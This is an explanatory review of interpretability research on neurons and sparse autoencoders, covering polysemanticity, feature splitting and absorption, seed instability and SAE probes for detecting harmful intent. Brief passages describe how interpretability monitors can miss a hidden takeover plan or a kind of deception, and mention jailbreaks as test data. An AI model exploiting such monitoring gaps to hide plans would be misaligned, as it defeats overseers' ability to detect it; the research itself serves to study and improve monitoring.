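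His first example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He looked again at the images and decided that it detects a pointed V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra images help test the V-shape explanation, because a person can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The explanation fits the neuron's responses to them, which the label "cats and cars" could not predict.

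The strongest evidence comes from retraining the vision model. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If neurons became polysemantic because a network had too few of them for its concepts, the smallest versions should instead have mixed the most unrelated concepts.

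He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

Other neurons look polysemantic until someone works out what the text means. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the example of a neuron in a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64 text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that they contained "pr" words too.

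In modern language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, as separate units. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

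If he is right, neurons have a big advantage over features. They are part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network that may introduce errors, and the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

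| Measurement | Units | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons | Explanation captures over 50% of the variance | 1.7% |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons in a one-layer model | One person's rating, from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random GPT-2 XL neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

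The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects several changes, and Mowshowitz warns that it is not a like-for-like comparison. Both GPT-2 XL rows describe the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion or the choice of sample. Only the step from 70% to 90% could be due to newer models having cleaner neurons, and even that might partly reflect the switch from neurons to poles. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles.

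The criterion probably matters a great deal. The 2023 standard required an explanation to predict how active a neuron was on each token, while the 2026 standard required only that a neuron have a main function that an investigator could recognise. Both standards are reasonable, but a neuron can easily meet the 2026 standard but fail the 2023 one.

Counting a neuron's meanings is also difficult. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to break a neuron's activity into simple conditions, then groups similar conditions. Without its final refinement step, the system found about five groups per neuron at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, one neuron could have a group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Cammarata might consider several such groups offshoots of one function. He accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing, and says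 he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

### How much depends on weak activations

Cammarata also acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related subjects. In the small samples he studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures of subjects, counting only strong activations.

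In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations can safely be ignored in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. It is less clear whether 2.9% is small, since Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary also recovered nearly all of the loss and still missed much of what the model had learned.

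Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Three per cent is about one activation in 33, and hardly any collection of text mentions the Titanic that often. If the same cut-offs apply to a neuron like Cammarata's, most of its influential activations must fall on something other than the Titanic, perhaps the voyages and steam engines. Huben's objection to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature also applies here.

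Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. They grouped its activations into *modes* with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Research agents also wrote a description of each neuron. In one of several tests, a judge was 95% accurate at using these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text. But a label that is far too broad can reach the same score, as the landmarks example shows.

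A vague description is less likely to pass the other tests. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In another, they used descriptions to write text that made neurons more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much stronger evidence than the 95% figure, although the repair test covers only strong activations.

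### Judging a neuron by its output

Most automated labels describe the text that makes a neuron active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has one fixed output vector, and its activation determines only how much of that vector it adds and with which sign.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem polysemantic, because the two questions are about unrelated subjects. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Cammarata makes the same point about his Titanic neuron, whose supposedly unrelated activations often came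 just before the word "boat".

In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since it is compatible with a neuron representing one thing in a recipe and something unrelated in a legal contract, as long as the neuron never contributes both at the same time.

Their work also shows why features would still be useful even if neurons were readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A single feature can combine such scattered contributions into one direction, as the bridge feature seems to do. Individual neurons can still be useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that using neurons to change a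 model's behaviour worked about as well as trained steering methods.

Even if every neuron responded to a single feature, there would still be superposition in the residual stream, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be orthogonal.

### Replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The later experiments partly address this because they test descriptions against what neurons do, rather than relying only on someone's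 judgement that a set of examples belongs together.

They don't address his other concern, completeness. Knowing what a neuron or an SAE feature does most of the time doesn't guarantee that it does nothing else. Nanda's example, in the Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An investigator could describe both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

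The results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, the user testingthewaters asks what passages Goodfire used and lists kinds that would be harder, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on these, and researchers most need to understand a model when its input is unusual.

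## Split, absorbed and unstable features

A feature can have an accurate label and still not match anything the model uses. Dictionary learning often fails two tests that it should pass if it recovers a model's underlying factors: a larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one plus some new ones, and two training runs on the same activations should produce the same features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). The alternative is that each dictionary is one of many workable descriptions of the same activations.

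### Splitting

The dictionary of one million features for Claude 3 Sonnet has a single San Francisco feature. Two features replace it in the dictionary of four million, and eleven replace it in the dictionary of 34 million. Templeton and colleagues found that the features in the larger dictionaries point in similar directions to the original but represent more specific concepts, a pattern called *feature splitting*.

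Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants to detect both kinds of token can use both features.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that don't come from a split. Near the bridge feature, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features, but the smallest has nothing related in that neighbourhood.

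Leask and colleagues measured how common each case is by *stitching* dictionaries together. They added features one at a time from a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 1,536 features to one with 768, and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. Most of the features that lowered the error had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary. By that cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 features were new.

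Some of the others each resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that features also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover them with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active for that input. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding information, and the dictionary no longer has a feature for blue.

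### Taking features apart

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* rebuilds each direction from about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

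This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries often overlap with several broader ones, but weaker evidence that the model has no separate direction for Einstein. The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the feature directions. And if a model did have a separate Einstein direction, it might well lie close to the ones for scientists and Germany, in which case a meta-SAE would break it down in the same way.

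Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They tested only two language models, with dictionaries hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's largest.

### Features that come back

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that splitting may be only a stage. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ underlying factors, which have sufficiently distinct directions and occur in varied combinations. They prove that a dictionary that can use $K$ features at a time, but is too small for all the factors, should recover roughly the most common ones. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones.

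Whether merging features helps depends on $K$, the maximum number that can be active at once. If $K$ is two, the six features for colours and shapes describe every coloured shape perfectly, and merging them gains nothing. Merging helps if $K$ is one, or under an L1 penalty, which Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. They also examined three hierarchies: prefixes, geography and species. The dictionaries recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned as it grew further. By this theory, a general San Francisco feature could reappear in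 a dictionary larger than Anthropic's largest.

These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on features that don't just reflect their settings. However, embeddings of whole texts may be simpler than the activations of a model predicting the next token, and about 30% of the features did not persist.

### Absorption

When a feature splits, the narrower features can be used together. In *absorption*, which is harder to notice, a general feature seems to track a concept but doesn't activate on some clear examples of it, because a more specific feature activates instead.

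Chanin and colleagues studied this with first letters, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a list of words with their first letters and had it give the next word's first letter. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the first letter from the model's activations, and compared them with features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary did as well as the probes.

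One feature at layer 3 looked like a detector for tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the token "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. This second feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

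The researchers then removed the "short" feature, which affected the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that would naturally be labelled "short".

### Why sparsity favours absorption

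Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for "short" is then $g + s$. As with any frequent combination, one merged feature along $g + s$ has a lower L1 penalty than two separate features, about 1.41 instead of 2. The general "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $g$ twice. It can still be active on "snake" and "seven".

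Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the specific feature's direction changes from $s$ to $s + \delta g$, while the general feature's encoder subtracts $\delta s$. On "short", the general feature now has strength $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the penalty, counting the lengths of the directions, is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

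The penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result for a penalty that counts only the strengths, which falls from 2 to 1.

They also confirmed the effect on artificial data with four factors and an SAE with four features. When the factors occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific factor could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general one, even though it had enough features for all four. Absorption was partial in more realistic cases. When the specific factor occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature was still active when both factors were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

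### How widespread absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has copied the information about the letter to a later token by then.

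The increase with dictionary size is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that broad features return in large dictionaries. The two studies used different models, measures and sparsity settings, and only a direct comparison could show which difference matters.

More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

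The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied had gaps that a second Arabic feature filled, and absorption may explain those gaps. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, a general landmark feature stayed active alongside the bridge feature, so the bridge feature had not fully absorbed it.

Someone who uses a feature as an alarm may not discover its gaps until it fails. A feature for deception could be active on most lies but inactive on one kind that has its own feature, and someone looking at its strongest examples would not see this. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to fix the problem. Chanin and colleagues also suggest sparse coding methods that build in a hierarchy, and they hope meta-SAEs can separate what absorption has merged.

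### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only the seeds differed.

The researchers paired every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were.

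They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been unmatched. So some features recur in most runs, but many rarely recur.

Features that recurred more often tended to have better automated interpretability scores. But some features without a match scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. A single training run therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful.

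Overlap fell with dictionary size and with the number of active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet use the more stable design but are far larger than any in the study, so it is hard to say how many of their features would recur.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries can't be used to answer the question either. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for all of them, which could make features from different layers look more alike.

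### Seven of twenty-two safety features

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben took 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's list for the one-million-feature dictionary and looked for related features in its list for the 34-million-feature dictionary. He found counterparts for seven. For example, he matched "villainous plots to take over the world" with "expressions of desire to seize power". He found none for phishing, betrayal or the enrichment of nuclear material. He concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that whether an SAE finds a particular important feature may depend on the random seed.

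A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance of finding counterparts for at least some of the missing features with access to Anthropic's feature map. Huben thought this plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features it listed.

The reply is convincing because a feature missing from a list may still be in the dictionary, and the tally compares dictionaries of different sizes, not different seeds. Huben also matched features by their descriptions, which could make unrelated features look alike. Paulo and Belrose provide much better evidence for his concern.

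### Good reconstruction before stable features

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs before its features settle. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and matched the features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet by 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full run. Stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary whose features were still changing.

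Some of this instability may not matter. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that stay the same from run to run. If so, different runs may describe the same part of the activation space using different directions within it.

### Conditions for recovery

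*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines when two training runs should agree. They call an SAE *nearly identifiable* if, given unlimited data, independent runs produce almost the same dictionary and the same strengths, apart from the order and signs of the features.

Two SAE training runs could learn the same dictionary and still report different active features for the same activation. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.4, 1.4). The first two directions reproduce it with strengths of 1.4 each, and the last two do so with strengths of 1 each. A TopK SAE that keeps two features has no sparsity penalty to favor one pair over the other, so each run could use a different pair. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist at any sparsity level of two or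 more features.

They give four conditions that together make an SAE nearly identifiable:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The training data covers the activations densely enough.
- Features that are active together, or on two different tokens, point in sufficiently distinct directions.
- Features occur in varied combinations. If two of them always occurred together, no method could tell them apart.

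The third condition has a precise form. Take all the features that are active on either of two tokens, and let $z$ be any list of strengths for them and $Dz$ the sum of their directions with those strengths. For some small $\delta$, we need

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

This prevents different codes from producing the same activation. In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives a nonzero $z$, with strengths of 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1, for which $Dz$ is zero.

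The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet probably don't meet the first condition, since they leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. While formalising the proofs in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers also found that the theorem's original assumption about varied data was too weak, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

Nelson and colleagues also changed the TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the third condition, and had the encoder refine its output over five rounds. Below, "agreement" between two runs means the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either.

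| Design | Agreement, artificial data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With added penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With repeated encoding | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, separate training runs of the full design learned almost the same features. On Pythia, the design had the best reconstruction, but its runs matched each other less closely than those of the original TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The data may also not be made of sparse directions in the way the theory assumes.

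Even if every run learned the same features, that would not prove that the features match underlying factors. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so all the runs could learn the same absorbed features.

### Loops and other curved shapes

Another explanation for instability is that some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle. If a model gives similar activations to neighbouring days, the seven days form a loop, which no single direction can describe. Researchers call such a curved shape a *manifold*. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work by Joshua Engels and others, in which a cluster of GPT-2 features formed a loop for the days of the week.

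In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Days formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape. But the researchers chose concepts that naturally vary along a scale or a cycle, so the result doesn't show how much of a model's activations has this form.

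An SAE can represent a loop with a small fixed group of features that together span the loop's plane, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, or it can *tile* the loop with a separate feature for each stretch. A sparsity penalty tends to favour tiling. If the loop is a circle of radius 1, a single feature pointing at Wednesday reproduces that day with a penalty of 1, while using two perpendicular features can bring a penalty of up to 1.41.

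The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of the model. The features overlapped and were partly redundant, and reconstructing a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions. The researchers call this *dilution*, as distinct from clean capture or clean tiling. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active at every tenth year, and others for the decade.

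This could explain part of the seed dependence. A circle can be divided into arcs starting from any point, so two runs may place their features differently and still describe the circle equally well. This may also explain some steering failures, since strengthening one local feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

Bhalla and colleagues try to repair this by grouping features after training. They fit a statistical model that estimates whether activity in one feature makes activity in another more or less likely, after accounting for all the other features. Both kinds of link matter because features that cover different parts of the same shape are rarely active together. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. Grouping features by the similarity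 of their directions, a more obvious approach, did not separate the known shapes. They still call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Some of a dictionary's reconstruction error comes from concepts it has no feature for. The GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 has nothing similar. Where that feature is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues saw the same pattern on average across all 657 features that were new in the larger dictionary. The smaller dictionary was therefore leaving out some information about these concepts, not just describing them more coarsely.

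Adding features reduces this part of the error, with diminishing returns. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, doubling the number of features from 768 to 1,536 lowered the squared error by 0.50, to 2.22, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered the error by only 0.07, to 1.14.

Other parts of the error come from the method itself, through shrinkage and the limits of a single-pass encoder. Curved shapes add to the error when a few straight directions approximate them badly. Chanin and colleagues also cite a finding by Engels and others that some of the error does not break down into a sum of directions, so a larger dictionary of the same kind may never capture all of it.

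The unexplained part of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations could be mostly rare concepts, which more features would recover, or mostly structure that no list of directions describes well. Explained variance does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

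## Using features for detection and auditing

A dictionary that misses concepts and changes from one training run to the next may still be useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as catching deception, they should already make some previously difficult task possible.

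Researchers have tried using features for *detection* and *discovery*. In detection, they know the concept in advance, such as a harmful request, and want to tell when it is present. In discovery, they want to learn what a model represents, or what a collection of text contains, without knowing what to look for.

### Probes on 113 datasets

The usual tool for detection is a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to learn a weight for each entry of an activation. An SAE probe learns a weight for each feature's strength instead. Many researchers expected SAE probes to do better when training data is scarce or misleading, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns.

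In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the last token's activation at layer 20. For the SAE probes, they encoded this activation with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They trained the standard classifiers, which ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network, on the raw activations.

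The researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have unfairly favoured SAEs. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

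With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Harder conditions, where SAE probes were supposed to do well, did not help them:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful improvement |
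| Wrong labels | Up to half flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Changed test data | 8 tasks, with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One failure in the last row was a feature for "living room". Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Evidently, not every feature for a clear concept is active in many languages the way the Golden Gate Bridge feature was.

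### An advantage that disappeared

Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. Their probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which lets a classifier use evidence that comes well before the last token.

When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline could still use only the last token. When they gave the baseline a form of attention that learns which tokens to weigh most, and let both methods choose between one token and the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

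Anthropic's baseline took the highest value of each entry of the raw activation across the prompt. This puts ordinary probes at a disadvantage, because a single feature often has a particular meaning, while a single entry of the residual stream does not. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the same pattern throughout the project, with SAEs looking promising until they were compared with a carefully built baseline.

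The study also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues studied in more depth the task of deciding whether a user is asking for something harmful. Their training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary tasks. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also wrote harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. The final test used different datasets, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

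A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on the final test, which used unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the final test. The researchers had predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

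They suspected that the dictionaries had been trained on too few conversations, a weakness the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries share. Further training on chats closed only about half the performance gap with the linear probe.

The features did not capture some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A dictionary that looks adequate for a task can therefore prove inadequate when the kind of prompt changes.

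### Why labelled data favours the simpler method

Let an activation $x$ be the sum of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and its error $e$. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e,$$

and a probe on the reconstruction has only the first term. The SAE learned without knowing the task, so nothing in its training protected the information that the task needs. The linear probe can use all of $x$, and the labels tell it which direction separates the classes.

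Restricting a detector to a few features hurts its performance more. If the best direction for detecting a concept is an equal mix of 100 orthogonal feature directions, the closest direction built from 16 of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.4 with it. Harmful intent could well be such a mixture, because it covers fraud, violence, drugs and much else, and depends on what the data's labellers consider harmful. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation of their result. Others are that the SAE lacked some of the necessary features or had learned them badly, and that misleading patterns had features too. They could not tell which explanation was right.

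Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that experiments of this kind do not test whether an SAE has broken activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a classifier that depends on just a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own study. A DeepMind researcher replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. Marks is right that the experiments cannot show whether an SAE has found a model's underlying factors, but someone choosing a monitor needs only the comparison, which favours linear probes.

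Features might still help where labels cannot isolate the concept. SAEBench's example was a classifier that judges people's professions by their gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the labels can't separate profession from gender, but a person who reads the feature descriptions can remove the features about gender. Marks and others had done this in earlier work. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than they had thought. Marks still considers the approach promising where no such shortcut exists, although one person who replied questioned whether people would often be unable to collect better data.

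Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance based on their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant ones. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on changed test data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in data had lowered it.

### Finding flaws in the data

Both teams found features useful for something they were not testing. When Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them either. The published results therefore understate what the SAE contributed.

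Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for full stops distinguished ChatGPT's texts from people's with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in their dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the output of a feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and often the label seemed to be wrong. When three language models judged a sample of 1,000 sentences, their majority judgement differed from the official label on 25% of them. On mislabelled sentences, the feature matched the models' majority judgement more often than probes trained on the faulty labels did. This is expected, because the SAE was trained without the labels.

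But simpler methods could find both flaws. Logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran their classifier for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, it was most active on punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage because public dictionaries already come with descriptions and examples. SAEs can also separate patterns that a single probe would mix together.

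### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the difference between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains most of the conflicting results about SAEs. Probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model all start with a concept that somebody specifies, while discovery produces the concept as its output. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have named the concept beforehand as the answer to the question. For example, an editor who understands surprise may not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

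Their main example starts from a collection of headlines with data on how many people clicked on them:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, which turns it into a hypothesis about what readers like.
4. Label headlines directly for the described concept and check whether it really predicts clicks.

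In a study led by Movva, this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. A related study applied SAEs to the human preference judgements that developers use to train chatbots. The human judges often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

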